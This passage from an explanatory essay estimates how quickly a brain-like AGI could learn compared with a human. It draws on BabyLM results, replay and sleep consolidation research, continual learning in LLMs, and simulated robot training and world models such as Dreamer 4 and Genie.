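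Developers have also had little reason to use less text. When Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents based on related ones in its own training set, they gained up to about 60% of the improvement that twenty times more original text would have brought. Methods like this could narrow the gap considerably, though a factor of twenty is much smaller than 74,000.

In an online discussion in 2026, Byrnes agreed that it is unfair to compare a teenager's few dozen hours of driving lessons with a car company's data while ignoring the teenager's earlier life. He imagined a fair test in which engineers gave a general-purpose learning algorithm the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then a few dozen hours of lessons in a new practical skill. He argued that no known algorithm would learn the skill as a teenager does, because companies would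 already be using one that could. A defender of current methods replied that some algorithmic ideas were missing, but expected them to require more computing and thought the model might also have to be much larger than a car's computer could hold.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, but what they still disagree about directly affects reading speed. If a learner gets more out of each experience by doing more computation on it, the same chips will get through fewer experiences per second. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program from Wang and colleagues (2024), works this way. It builds a model of the game, uses it to plan, and goes back over old experience as its model improves. Starting from scratch, with about two hours of play per game, it beat the human reference score in 15 of 26 Atari games. In Private Eye, which requires long exploration with few rewards, it scored 100 against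 a human's 70,000 or so. Byrnes doesn't think such replaying should count as efficiency in a comparison with people. A person going over a memory is hardly taking in anything new, so the human learning time already includes the time spent on it.

### Models trained on a child's ration of text

Since 2023, the BabyLM Challenge has invited researchers to train language models on 100 million words or fewer, roughly the number a child encounters by early adolescence. It is the most direct test so far of what current methods can learn from a human amount of text. Entrants submitted 32 models to the third round (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). The organisers allowed up to ten passes through the 100 million words, so a model could see a billion words, whereas children hear most sentences only once.

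The main grammar test has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best results from several years. The top model, GPT-BERT, scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual adults score close to 90%, and their pooled answers reach 96%. Children seem to process grammar much like adults by age five, after hearing about 50 million words.

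The four-point gap with human performance is small. Charpentier and colleagues found that some of the small models were comparable on this test to a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, which had trained on vastly more text. For ordinary grammar, then, most of the extra text seems unnecessary. In their report on the first round, Wilcox and the other organisers (2025) concluded that models can learn robust generalisations about language from a human-sized dataset, though not by mechanisms that resemble a child's.

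The results are much worse on rarer constructions, the kind that linguists cite when they argue that children must have some inborn knowledge of grammar. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on one test of them. It did little better than chance at forming questions, and Bazin and colleagues report that this hardly changed with more text. They also found no consistent difference between models trained on speech to children and models trained on text such as Wikipedia, which they take as a sign that the models learn differently from children.

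Grammar is also only a small part of what an adult knows. In the 2025 round, models barely beat guessing on a test of basic knowledge about the world. They also failed to develop reliable in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the input. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the circuits for this ability appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times what a person meets by adulthood. This counts against the view that LLMs learn as efficiently as people once they have a good foundation, because building that foundation takes far more text than a person meets by adulthood.

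Progress has been slow. None of the 2025 entries in the 100-million-word category beat GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, on the overall average. For the 2026 round, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a track covering English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score on that track was 80.75% in early May, though the track is harder to compare with the earlier ones. The entrants are mostly academic groups with small models, and a large company might do better if it tried. But in the text-only categories, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong link between how much computing a team used and how well its model scored.

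### Does thinking speed up along with reading?

Students learning calculus from a textbook stop, reread paragraphs, and work through exercises, so they take longer than a reading speed of 238 words a minute implies. The psychologist Ronald Carver proposed that people slow down to 200 words a minute when they read to learn and 138 when they memorise, but Brysbaert found no good evidence for such "gears", except that people can scan a text faster than they read it. A more cautious estimate keeps the same reading speed and adds time for thought.

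| Time to get through 200 million words | At human speed | Speed-up of 10 | Speed-up of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous reading at 238 words a minute | 580 days | 58 days | 6 days |
| Continuous reading at 138 words a minute | 2.8 years | 101 days | 10 days |
| Nine hours of thought for every hour of reading | 16 years | 19 months | 58 days |

The last row's total of 140,000 hours is very generous, since a person is awake for only about 105,000 hours before turning eighteen. Even so, the machine would finish in two months at a speed-up of 100. At a speed-up of 10, it would need more than a year and a half, so the higher end of Byrnes's range matters much more once the estimate includes time to think.

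The table assumes that thinking speeds up as much as reading does, which isn't true of LLMs. They can process all the words of a passage at once, but they do much of their reasoning by writing, and they have to write one token at a time because each depends on those before it. DeepSeek advertised V3 as writing 60 tokens a second, about eleven times faster than a person reads. That is close to the bottom of Byrnes's range of 10 to 100, although specialised chips have run other LLMs considerably faster. In a brain-like AGI, reading and thinking would probably speed up by similar amounts, since in Byrnes's and George's view the same cortical algorithm does both. The writing speed of LLMs is therefore a better guide than their reading speed to how fast such a system might be.

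A machine could also do most exercises at its own speed. It can check a proof or a translation against the answer in the book as fast as it can think. But a program test that takes ten seconds would still take ten seconds, which would feel like 17 minutes to a learner sped up 100 times, though it could work on something else in the meantime. The number of attempts matters more. If a student needs two tries at a problem and a machine needs a thousand, as Patel says current models often do, the machine will take five times as long as the student even when it works 100 times faster.

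## Could the learning done in sleep be speeded up?

Byrnes includes sleep among the things a machine could do much faster than a person, but he gives no argument for it. It may seem to need none, since computers don't get tired. Yet a machine that merely stayed awake would gain little. A person who sleeps eight hours a night is awake for 16 hours in every 24, so removing sleep gives a speed-up factor of only

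24 ÷ 16 = 1.5

That would cut twenty years to a little over thirteen. Children sleep longer, but even ten hours a night would raise the factor only to 1.7.

Sleep becomes a serious obstacle to faster learning if the machine needs it and can't do it more quickly than a person. Suppose a machine did a day's waking learning 100 times faster than a person, in just under ten minutes, but then took eight hours to consolidate it. Overall, it would learn only about three times as fast as a person.

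| Time for twenty years of days and nights | Sleep at human speed | Sleep 10 times faster | Sleep 100 times faster | No sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waking learning at human speed | 20 years | 14 years | 13.4 years | 13.3 years |
| Waking learning 10 times faster | 8 years | 2 years | 17 months | 16 months |
| Waking learning 100 times faster | 6.8 years | 10 months | 10 weeks | 7 weeks |

To finish within a year, a machine that did everything else 100 times faster would have to speed up its sleep about eightfold or do without it.

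### What a machine might need sleep for

Part of sleep is bodily upkeep, in which cells restore their energy reserves and clear away waste. A machine can skip this, because fans can cool it while it runs and technicians can replace worn parts.

Consolidation is harder to dismiss. If the brain learns partly by going back over the day's experiences, a machine with a similar learning algorithm needs to do something equivalent.

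The sleeping brain may also do some thinking by combining memories in new ways as well as storing them. A machine could do this at any hour, as fast as it does its other thinking. The earlier reading estimate allows nine hours of thought for every hour of reading, which leaves plenty of time for it. So which column of the table applies depends mainly on consolidation.

### A fast store and a slow learner

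People with damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, struggle to form lasting memories of new events. They also lose memories from a period before the injury, which can span 15 years or more in severe cases, but keep older ones. In one experiment, rats received 15 electric shocks in an unfamiliar chamber. When researchers destroyed the hippocampus a day later, the rats showed hardly any fear of the chamber. Rats that had the operation 28 days after the shocks were much more afraid. Forgetting alone would have made the older memory weaker, so the brain must have been strengthening it or moving it elsewhere.

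McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, proposed that the brain has two learning systems that work together:

1. An experience produces a pattern of activity across the cortex. The hippocampus quickly stores a compressed sketch of it, while the connections in the cortex change only slightly.
2. Later, during recall, rest or sleep, the hippocampus reactivates the pattern in the cortex.
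3. Each reactivation changes the cortical connections slightly again, in between reactivations of other memories.
4. After enough repetitions, the cortex can reproduce the pattern without help from the hippocampus.

The cortex could store the memory directly if it made bigger changes, but this would damage the memories already stored there. McClelland and colleagues showed why with a small artificial network that had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they presented the penguin facts repeatedly on their own, the network learned them quickly, but it began to give the same answers for other animals, and to some extent even for plants. When they mixed the penguin facts in with the old material, the network took longer to learn them, but this did very little damage to its earlier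 learning.

Researchers call this kind of damage catastrophic forgetting. An earlier experiment compared a network with people who learned a list of word pairs and then a second list that paired the same first words with new second words. People could still recall more than half of the first list after learning the second. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got any of the second list right.

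Small changes also keep chance events from distorting what the cortex learns. One simple rule adjusts the connection *w* between two neurons by

Δ*w* = *ε*(*a*₁*a*₂ − *w*)

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the activity levels of the neurons and *ε* is the step size, between 0 and 1. If *ε* is 1, each new experience replaces the record of all earlier ones. If *ε* is 0.01, the connection holds a running average of roughly the last hundred experiences, which is a far better guide to what usually goes together. In one model of the developing visual system, the regularities were so faint that the network had to sample about 8,000 patterns to find out which way to change its connections.

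### How long do many small steps take?

The theory explains why consolidation needs many steps, but the steps need not take long. McClelland and colleagues described the process with an equation for the strength of a memory in the cortex, *C*, given its strength in the hippocampus, *H*, both on a scale from 0 to 1:

change in *C* per day = *ε* × *r* × *H* × (1 − *C*) − *d* × *C*

Here *r* is the number of replays a full-strength memory gets in a day, and *d* is the daily rate of forgetting in the cortex. The step size and the number of replays appear only as a product. A learner that replayed its memories 100 times as often would therefore build them up in the cortex 100 times as fast with the same step size.

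The researchers fitted this equation to four experiments. The best-fitting value of *ε* × *r* was 0.4 a day for rats remembering what another rat had eaten, 0.04 for the rats that had received shocks, 0.02 for monkeys that had learned which objects went with food, and 0.001 for people remembering television programmes. The human figure is uncertain because it comes from depressed patients who had received electroconvulsive treatment, which may have affected more than the hippocampus. Still, the 400-fold range suggests that no general law of learning requires consolidation to take weeks or years.

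The equation can't explain why the human value is so low. People may replay each memory less often because they have so many, in which case a machine could shorten the wait by replaying more. Or the human cortex may take smaller steps because human knowledge is more intricate, in which case a machine would have to take all those steps too. It would have to take them one after another, because changing one connection alters the effect of changing the others, so the network must recalculate after each step. Faster processors would help with this more than additional processors would.

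A machine that consolidated quickly would also need old material to mix with the new. A child gets some of this old material from the world, for example by seeing a sparrow the week after seeing a penguin. A machine that didn't wait for such encounters would have to store its old experiences or regenerate them.

*Hebbian plasticity in parallel synaptic pathways* notes later research showing that the cortex can absorb new memories rapidly when they fit a framework it has already learned. The 1995 network shows how this might work. The researchers told it only that a sparrow is a bird, while continuing to present the old material. The network represented the sparrow much like its robin and canary, and filled in the properties those two share without any further lessons. Learning about a sparrow takes little adjustment to existing knowledge, while learning about a penguin takes a good deal.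 Consolidation should therefore take the most work early in training, when a machine that started from random settings has no framework. By the time it was learning an adult's job, much of the new material would fit what it already knew, as the sparrow did.

Not everyone accepts the division into a fast store and a slow one. *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory* argues that there is too little evidence that the two systems differ in this way in learning speed and memory stability. Byrnes agrees that the hippocampus can learn from a single event while the cortex usually needs several, but he doubts that memories ever leave the hippocampus. Settling these disputes would tell engineers whether to copy the brain's arrangement, but either way, they would still need to stop new learning from overwriting old.

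### Replay in the sleeping brain

Neuroscientists can observe some of this process by recording many neurons while an animal performs a task, then looking for the same firing sequences while it sleeps. *Fast-forward playback of recent memory sequences in prefrontal cortex during sleep* (2007) describes such a study in rats that had repeatedly followed a fixed sequence. During sleep, the patterns in the prefrontal cortex ran six to seven times faster than when the rats were awake. Euston and colleagues suggested that the brain's own processing speed may be much higher than its waking pace, which depends on how fast the animal can act.

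Other recordings give a wider range. *A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay* cites speeds of about 20 times the original in the hippocampus and 5 to 10 times in the cortex. *Replay of procedural memory is independent of the hippocampus* reports that replay in the striatum, a region involved in learned routines, ranged from more than five times slower than the original to 20 times faster, with fast replay more common. Some of these sequences ran backwards. Replay also occurs in people. *Learned Motor Patterns Are Replayed in Human Motor Cortex during Sleep* describes neural sequences that reappeared overnight after a volunteer had learned to move a cursor using a brain implant.

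The twenty years of a human upbringing already include whatever time fast replay saves, so a machine can't count these speeds as an extra saving. To run the whole algorithm 100 times faster, it would have to run replay 100 times faster as well. The recordings do show that a brain can go over an experience in less time than the experience took. Even the brain's slow cells can do this, so consolidation probably doesn't depend on real-time playback.

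The brain may spend very little time replaying each memory. The replayed sequences in the striatum lasted only 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. In McClelland and colleagues' best simulation of the monkey experiment, the cortex replayed each of the oldest memories 48 times over about 15 weeks, in addition to the 15 original lessons. At 0.4 seconds each, those replays would take less than 20 seconds. This is only a rough illustration, because the number of replays is an estimate fitted to noisy data and a single replay may contain just a fragment of a memory. But if it is roughly right, consolidation takes weeks mainly because the replays are far apart.

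The speed of replay may also help the cortex learn. *A model of bi-directional interactions between complementary learning systems for memory consolidation* describes a simulation in which connections change more when neural activity rises and falls quickly, so the cortex learns more from compressed replay than from the original experience. An engineer who copied this rule would have to keep replay faster than waking activity even after speeding up both.

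A machine may also not be able to consolidate while it goes on learning. Replay in the hippocampus occurs during quiet rest as well as sleep, but *To Replay, Perchance to Consolidate* suggests that it may reach the cortex only in sleep, when conditions across the brain favour it. If the consolidation algorithm requires the network to ignore the outside world for a while, the machine will need periods of something like sleep, though they could be short.

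More replay isn't always better. Sun, Advani and colleagues (2023) modelled the brain's two learning systems in *Organizing memories for generalization in complementary learning systems* and found a conflict between memorising events and learning rules that apply to new ones. Copying memories into the cortex without selection can make the learner worse at generalising. A fast machine would have to choose what to consolidate, and nobody knows exactly how the brain chooses.

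### Giving an artificial network a sleep phase

In *Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) tested whether something like sleep could restore a network's old knowledge. They trained small networks to recognise ten kinds of image, two at a time. With handwritten digits, for example, a network learned 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, without seeing the earlier digits again.

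After each pair the network "slept". The researchers fed it random noise instead of real images, with each pixel on about as often as it had been in past training. They also changed how the network learned, so that a connection grew stronger when the neurons at both ends fired in turn, and weaker when the receiving neuron fired but the sending one did not. The noise contained no stored examples, so any replay had to come from what the connections had kept from earlier training.

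| Percentage of images recognised after all five pairs | Digits | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in sequence, no sleep | 19 | 20 | 19 |
| Pairs in sequence, with sleep | 48 | 42 | 45 |
| Orthogonal weight modification | 77 | 58 | 34 |
| Rehearsal with 0.75% of old images | 80 | 55 | 39 |
| Rehearsal and sleep | 86 | 68 | 58 |
| All ten kinds together | 98 | 88 | 72 |

Without sleep, the networks recognised little beyond the last pair. Sleep more than doubled their scores, so the old knowledge had survived in the connections even though the network could no longer use it. But networks given sleep alone still scored far below those that had learned everything together. On digits and clothing, sleep alone also did much worse than orthogonal weight modification, a method that restricts new learning to changes that disturb old tasks as little as possible. Combining sleep with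 rehearsal, in which the network sees a few stored examples again, gave the best of these results.

Sleep took about as much computing as training on another pair. If that were true of a brain-like system, sleep would take up about half its computing time, whereas people spend about a third of their time asleep. Tadros and colleagues think they could reduce the computing sleep requires, since the sleeping network needed far fewer inputs. Sleep can also reduce the amount of training needed. When they added it to an established rehearsal method that kept only 50 old digit images, one pass through each new pair did as well as ten passes without sleep. The reduction was smaller when the network stored more examples.

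These were tiny networks learning ten categories, and sleep sometimes slightly worsened performance on a task they had already learned well. The experiment is stronger evidence that offline processing can repair memories than that it could support a childhood's worth of learning. It also can't show how closely a machine should imitate real sleep. Neuroscientists still disagree about whether sleep weakens or strengthens the brain's connections overall.

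A network can also generate its own practice material. *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* (van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias, 2020) describes such replay as surprisingly efficient on toy problems. The network then doesn't have to store every old experience, but it has to remember the past well enough to produce useful examples of it.

### Continual learning in large models

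LLMs seem to forget less than small networks do. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that companies train them in several stages on very different material, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before. Larger networks have more room to keep tasks apart, and earlier training gives them knowledge that new material can fit into. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the news site Transformer, is more pessimistic and mentions some evidence that larger LLMs may forget more. Part of the disagreement may arise because developers take precautions, such as mixing old data with new, that can hide how much a model would otherwise forget.

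Companies normally freeze a model's weights, the strengths of its connections, after training. The model can still learn from its context window, the text it is currently processing, but it loses that learning when the text is removed. In the terms of the 1995 theory, it has something like a fast store and a slow learner, with no regular way to transfer learning between them.

Self-distillation fine-tuning, a method from 2026, transfers knowledge from a model's context into its weights. One copy of the model attempts a task unaided, while a second copy sees a worked example. Training then moves the first copy towards what the second would have written. In tests on new skills and new facts, the method beat ordinary training on worked examples and caused substantially less forgetting. One model learned several skills in succession without getting worse at the earlier ones.

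A later comparison tested methods on familiar LLM benchmarks arranged as sequences of tasks, and no method was best at everything. Changing only the model's instructions worked quickly on each new task but hurt performance on later ones. Distillation accumulated knowledge steadily but had trouble replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning was best at updating knowledge, though unreliable reward signals could disrupt it. Methods that compress the context saved computation but didn't make the model much better at learning new tasks.

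Google researchers have come closer to imitating the brain's consolidation. Titans, from December 2024, has a memory network that changes its own weights in response to surprising input. Hope, from November 2025, replaces parts of an LLM with blocks that update at different rates, so that information can pass from fast-changing blocks to more stable ones. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes an experiment in which models had to learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A standard LLM lost the first language when it learned the second, while a version with three levels of memory kept nearly all of it. The largest Hope model that the researchers trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading LLMs have.

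Some researchers have tried to skip the small steps. In February 2026, the company Sakana AI published a network that reads a document and immediately produces a small set of changes to an LLM's weights. It has learned to predict roughly what thousands of ordinary training steps would do. If this worked for most kinds of knowledge, consolidation could take almost no time. Its predictions are most likely to be accurate for material that resembles what the network has seen before, so it may fail on unfamiliar material.

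Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Hope was probably just making the model "forget a little bit less". Humans still have to select and package the data for such systems. Liu thinks a system that learned as people do would gather its own data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out that a mathematician who has mastered hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but LLMs don't reliably get this benefit when they learn a new field.

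Perfect retention might not be the right goal. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillotta, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that old knowledge gives a learner a head start on a new task but can also bias it. If the bias persists and the task lasts long enough, the learner would have done better to start afresh. Children learn many things they are better off outgrowing, such as a toddler's way of walking, so a sleep phase that preserved everything could slow the machine's later learning.

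### Byrnes on learning by imitation

In March 2026 Byrnes argued that LLMs could not pick up continual learning by imitating people who learn, even though they get much of their ability by imitating human writing. He imagined an LLM-style network watching a reinforcement-learning program play the video game Breakout. The program starts by playing at random and improves over a million rounds as it adjusts its weights. Developers then freeze the imitator's weights and let it play on alone. Byrnes predicted that the imitator would copy the play it had seen but would not discover much better strategies, though the original program might if it kept training.

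Byrnes's reason is that the frozen imitator would have to reproduce, in its temporary activity alone, what the other program achieves by changing its weights millions of times. Each change builds on the last, and the imitator has a limited number of layers for carrying out successive steps. He concluded that the only practical way to find out what millions of learning steps produce is to run them.

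Byrnes thinks a longer context would not help. In an experiment he proposed but nobody has run, an LLM would be trained on text with all linear algebra removed and then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. A student could work through the books over several weeks, and each chapter would make the next easier to understand. Byrnes expects the LLM to fail on hard questions that go beyond the books, because its weights would not change as it read.

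One reader replied that an LLM can work out more than a single pass through its layers allows, because it can write down a partial insight, read it back and build on it. The number of successive steps can then grow with the length of the text. Reinforcement learning could train the model to write explanations that suit its own way of processing text, and to try another when one fails. The stored results of reading those notes might then work much like updated weights.

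Byrnes answered that such notes are just more textbook material, which a model that doesn't understand matrices can't use. This seems too quick, because a good explanation can make a hard idea much easier to grasp, and he didn't say how much a model must understand before its own notes become useful. The reader conceded that current models are bad at this kind of learning and that training might be a very inefficient way to teach it. Another commenter thought the transformer design was the obstacle, and that a network with a large, continually updated internal memory could in principle get around it.

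Brain-like AGI would avoid the problem, because it would change its own connections as it learned. But if Byrnes's argument is correct, its developers could not take the shortcut of getting an adult-level system by having a frozen network watch another learner grow up. They would have to run the learning steps, including whatever steps the brain takes during sleep.

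## What can be practised in simulation, and what has to wait for the real world?

Reading and consolidation happen inside the machine, so faster hardware speeds them up. Practice also requires something outside the learner to respond. A ball takes one second to fall five metres, and a learner that thinks 100 times faster than a person still has to wait for it to land. Byrnes proposes to avoid this wait with virtual worlds that run faster than real time. Engineers have long trained robots and game-playing programs in simulators, sometimes giving them centuries of practice in a few weeks. But most of this practice came from running thousands of worlds at once, each at about normal speed.

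### More worlds or faster worlds

The amount of simulated practice a system gets in a day is

hours of practice per day = 24 × number of worlds × speed of each world

where a speed of 1 is real time. A thousand virtual rooms at normal speed produce 1,000 hours of practice every hour, and so does a single room that runs 1,000 times faster. But in the fast room, a learner could use what it found out in the first hour during the second, and so on up to the thousandth. In the thousand slow rooms, each copy of the learner would have lived through only one hour. Byrnes's "fast-forward" needs faster worlds, and a large total of simulated practice doesn't show that anyone has built them.

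The best-known total comes from AlphaStar, a program that beat two professional players of the war game StarCraft II in December 2018. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), each version of the program, or agent, experienced up to 200 years of play during 14 days of training:

200 × 365 days ÷ 14 days ≈ 5,200

The agents learned from many thousands of games running in parallel. Vinyals and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, give enough detail about a later, 44-day run to estimate how fast each game went. Every agent in training played 16,000 games at once, and the system processed about 50,000 of its steps per second. A step covered 0.37 seconds of play on average, so the speed of each game was roughly

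50,000 × 0.37 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 1.2

The system used each piece of experience twice. If the 50,000 steps include the repeats, the games ran at only about 0.6 times normal speed. Either way, nearly all of the gain came from the number of games.

Running games in parallel worked well for StarCraft because a game lasts an hour at most. An agent could try a strategy, see whether it won, and adjust, and running 16,000 games at once gave it plenty of attempts. If each game had lasted a year, the 44-day training run would have ended before any game finished. AlphaStar also needed 200 years of play, far more than any professional has had, because it learned slowly from each game, even after imitating a large collection of human ones. A learner as efficient as a person would need far less practice, but a larger share of it would probably have to happen in sequence.

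Robots that learn to walk give a similar result. In 2021, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot to cross slopes, stairs and rough ground in under 20 minutes on one graphics chip. They simulated 4,096 robots together. Between updates to the shared controller, each robot took 24 steps at 50 steps a second, and there were 1,500 updates:

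1,500 × 24 ÷ 50 = 720 seconds

Each simulated robot therefore moved for 12 minutes in a run that lasted almost 20 minutes, so the run was slower than real time, including the time spent learning. Together, the 4,096 robots got 34 days of practice.

There was also a limit to how far the researchers could divide up the practice. Training time fell almost in proportion as they added robots, up to about 4,000. With too many robots, each contributed less than half a second of movement between updates, and the controller learned badly because it takes about that long to tell whether a step was a good one. For other skills, a learner may need an unbroken stretch of experience lasting an afternoon or a year.

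Simulated worlds can still run fast. *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) describes modern physics simulators as massively parallel and faster than real time. Researchers have had little reason to speed up a single world, since their learning methods work well with many slow ones. Developers of a brain-like system would have a reason, but they would probably find it easy for simple worlds and hard for rich ones, because a simulator has to work out every contact between objects before it can go on to the next instant.

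### From simulated robots to real ones

Simulated practice is only useful if the skill also works in the real world, as walking now does. A two-legged robot typically needs tens of millions of interactions to learn a stable gait, which on real hardware would mean months of continuous operation and many falls. Nearly all researchers in the field therefore train in simulation and transfer the result to a real robot.

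Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained humanoid robots to walk in simulation in a quarter of an hour, using a single gaming graphics card. From run to run, they varied the robots' weight, the friction of the ground and the delay before a joint responded, and they shoved the robots every few seconds. A controller that copes with all these variations has a good chance of coping with the real world too. The researchers then put the controllers on two makes of humanoid robot. They separately trained one of the robots to perform a dance that lasts more than two minutes.

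The 15 minutes of training are only part of the work. As Seo and his co-workers explain, engineers train a controller, try it on the real machine, find errors in the simulator, correct them and train again until the robot is reliable. Faster training shortens each round, but the trials in between take place at normal speed, with people watching. An AGI might diagnose the simulator's errors itself and need fewer rounds, but it would still need trials on the real robot to reveal them.

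By October 2026, simulated training could teach a wider range of movements with much less computing. In *SuperMimic*, Liao, Shao and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid robot to reproduce movements from a library of human motion recordings. After three hours of training on one chip, SuperMimic outperformed a rival system that had trained for a week on 128 less powerful chips. On a test of 129,514 movements, it failed 25 times, compared with 179 for the rival. SuperMimic's controller also worked on a physical robot.

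SuperMimic learned this quickly by practising mostly inside a world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action. The robot first tried things in an ordinary physics simulator, and the network learned to predict the results. The controller then practised on the network's predictions, 32 steps at a time. The world model produced practice more than ten times as fast as the simulator. It also let the researchers calculate how a small change to each action would have changed the outcome, instead of finding out by trial and error. With this information, the controller matched the best result of the standard trial-and-error method using about 1/64 as many imagined steps. The second saving is more interesting here because it reduces how much practice the learner needs instead of supplying more.

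Robots have made less progress in simulation at using their hands than at walking. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) describes a robot arm that learned from about 800 simulated demonstrations per task and no real ones. The real arm succeeded in 35% of its attempts, with ten attempts at each task. Simulation was useful, since comparison systems that had learned from 10 or 50 real demonstrations did worse, but a 35% success rate is too low for most practical work. Handling objects is harder to simulate than walking, which involves only a few stiff feet and the ground. Handling a cup, a cable or a wet cloth involves slipping, bending and small forces that simulators reproduce poorly, and tiny errors can make the grip fail.

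### Worlds learned from video

A world model can also learn from recordings of real or virtual places, which would spare engineers from having to program every object. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained one called Dreamer 4 on 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, a game in which players dig, build and make tools. An agent then practised inside the model without playing the game itself. In the real game, it found a diamond in 0.7% of hour-long attempts. No earlier agent had found one after learning from recordings alone, since the task takes about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Experienced players take about 20 minutes on average.

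Dreamer 4 produces 21 frames a second on one chip, so it simulates Minecraft, which runs at 20, in almost exactly real time. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, which generates a world from a written description, also runs in real time, at 24 frames a second (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025, *Genie 3*). A learner sped up 100 times would need 2,400 frames a second to see such a world move at a natural pace. Extra chips can easily run more copies of the world, but speeding up one copy is harder because each frame depends on the last.

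Better design might increase speed more than extra chips would. Hafner and colleagues started with a standard model that ran at 0.8 frames a second and made it almost 27 times faster through a series of changes, which also made its pictures more accurate. Another improvement of that size would take such a model to nearly 30 times real time. Nobody knows whether that is possible, but it would be unwise to treat the speeds of 2025 and 2026 as a limit.

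The worlds also stay consistent only briefly. Dreamer 4's memory covers the last 9.6 seconds, so a player who turns away for longer may come back to a different room. Genie 3's memory covers about a minute, and the model allows only a limited range of actions and can't accurately simulate several people or animals interacting. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, describe better physics and more natural human motion in Genie 3's successor, which appeared on 27 October 2026 and also runs in real time. 喻 (2026), in *谷歌发布新一代世界模型Genie 4，加强物理AI技术布局*, reported from the company's press briefing that the new model keeps a scene consistent for about two minutes, twice as long as Genie 3, but that objects and details still drift over time. Two minutes is enough to practise pouring tea, but learning to run a kitchen would require a world that still contained the same kitchen the next day.

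A conventional simulator, like those in video games, can keep a kitchen consistent indefinitely because it stores the position of every object. Developers could use this kind of simulator for the lasting layout and a learned model for the details. For simulating a childhood's worth of experience, a combination like this looks more promising than either alone.

If a robot practises in a learned world and the model wrongly predicts that a cup will stay upright, nothing in the practice will reveal the mistake. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) identifies the main risk of imagined practice as wrong predictions that may produce no sign of failure. Running the learned world faster would also let the robot practise its mistakes faster. *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that researchers still need real interaction, or recordings they have held back, to check what a robot has learned in imagination.

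### The case that the world sets the pace

Jeff Hawkins, who co-founded Numenta with George, also thinks intelligence comes from a common algorithm in the cortex. But in his book *A Thousand Brains* (2021), he argued that a faster brain would not gain knowledge proportionally faster. On his theory, the cortex learns a model of the world by moving the body, sensing what changes, and correcting its predictions. A machine that worked the same way would have to acquire much of its knowledge by acting in the world, and thinking faster would not speed up the events it had to observe.

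This argument is good for knowledge that nobody has yet. People can't program a simulator to reveal how an untested drug affects the liver, because they would have to know the answer to write the program. The argument is much weaker for knowledge that a competent adult already has. People have already found out how ladders tip and how dough rises, and have often filmed it. A virtual world can also meet Hawkins's requirement that the learner move and sense, provided that the world responds correctly. His argument therefore applies more to what happens after the machine has caught up with adults than to how long catching up takes.

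Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, raises a more practical objection in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an exchange with Ajeya Cotra. He argues that AI systems will often have to learn to handle unusual cases while doing real tasks inside real organisations. The developers of a travel-booking agent, for example, have to wait for it to encounter a cancelled connection or a misspelled passport name, and customers may refuse to let it learn on their trips. While a poor research summary wastes ten minutes, a poor booking can strand a family at an airport, so developers can't simply let the agent fail until it improves.

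Cotra asked what would follow if training on games, code and other simulated tasks made a system good at learning in general, so that it might need very little practice at booking travel. Narayanan accepted that this, or truly convincing simulations, would count heavily against his view. He said he would also find it "super convincing" if a small team could build an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding, even if the agent was too slow and expensive to sell.

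The disagreement is largely about how much a system learns from each failure. If an agent needs thousands of cancelled connections before it can handle them, it can improve only as fast as real trips happen. A new employee at a travel agency needs only a few, plus some advice from a colleague, and may be useful within weeks. Byrnes assumes a machine that learns like the employee. Narayanan's speed limit would still apply, but the machine would need weeks of experience instead of centuries.

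In a 2025 article in *Science Robotics*, Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a "100,000-year data gap" between robots and language models. A person would need roughly that long to read the text used to train a large language model. (At the reading speed used earlier, DeepSeek-V3's training text would take some 90,000 years.) Robots have no comparable data, because the internet contains plenty of writing but hardly any records of, say, the forces in a plumber's hands. Goldberg doubts that simulation or video will soon fill the gap for skilled handling. He recommends using conventional engineering to make robots good enough to be worth their cost, and collecting data while they work.

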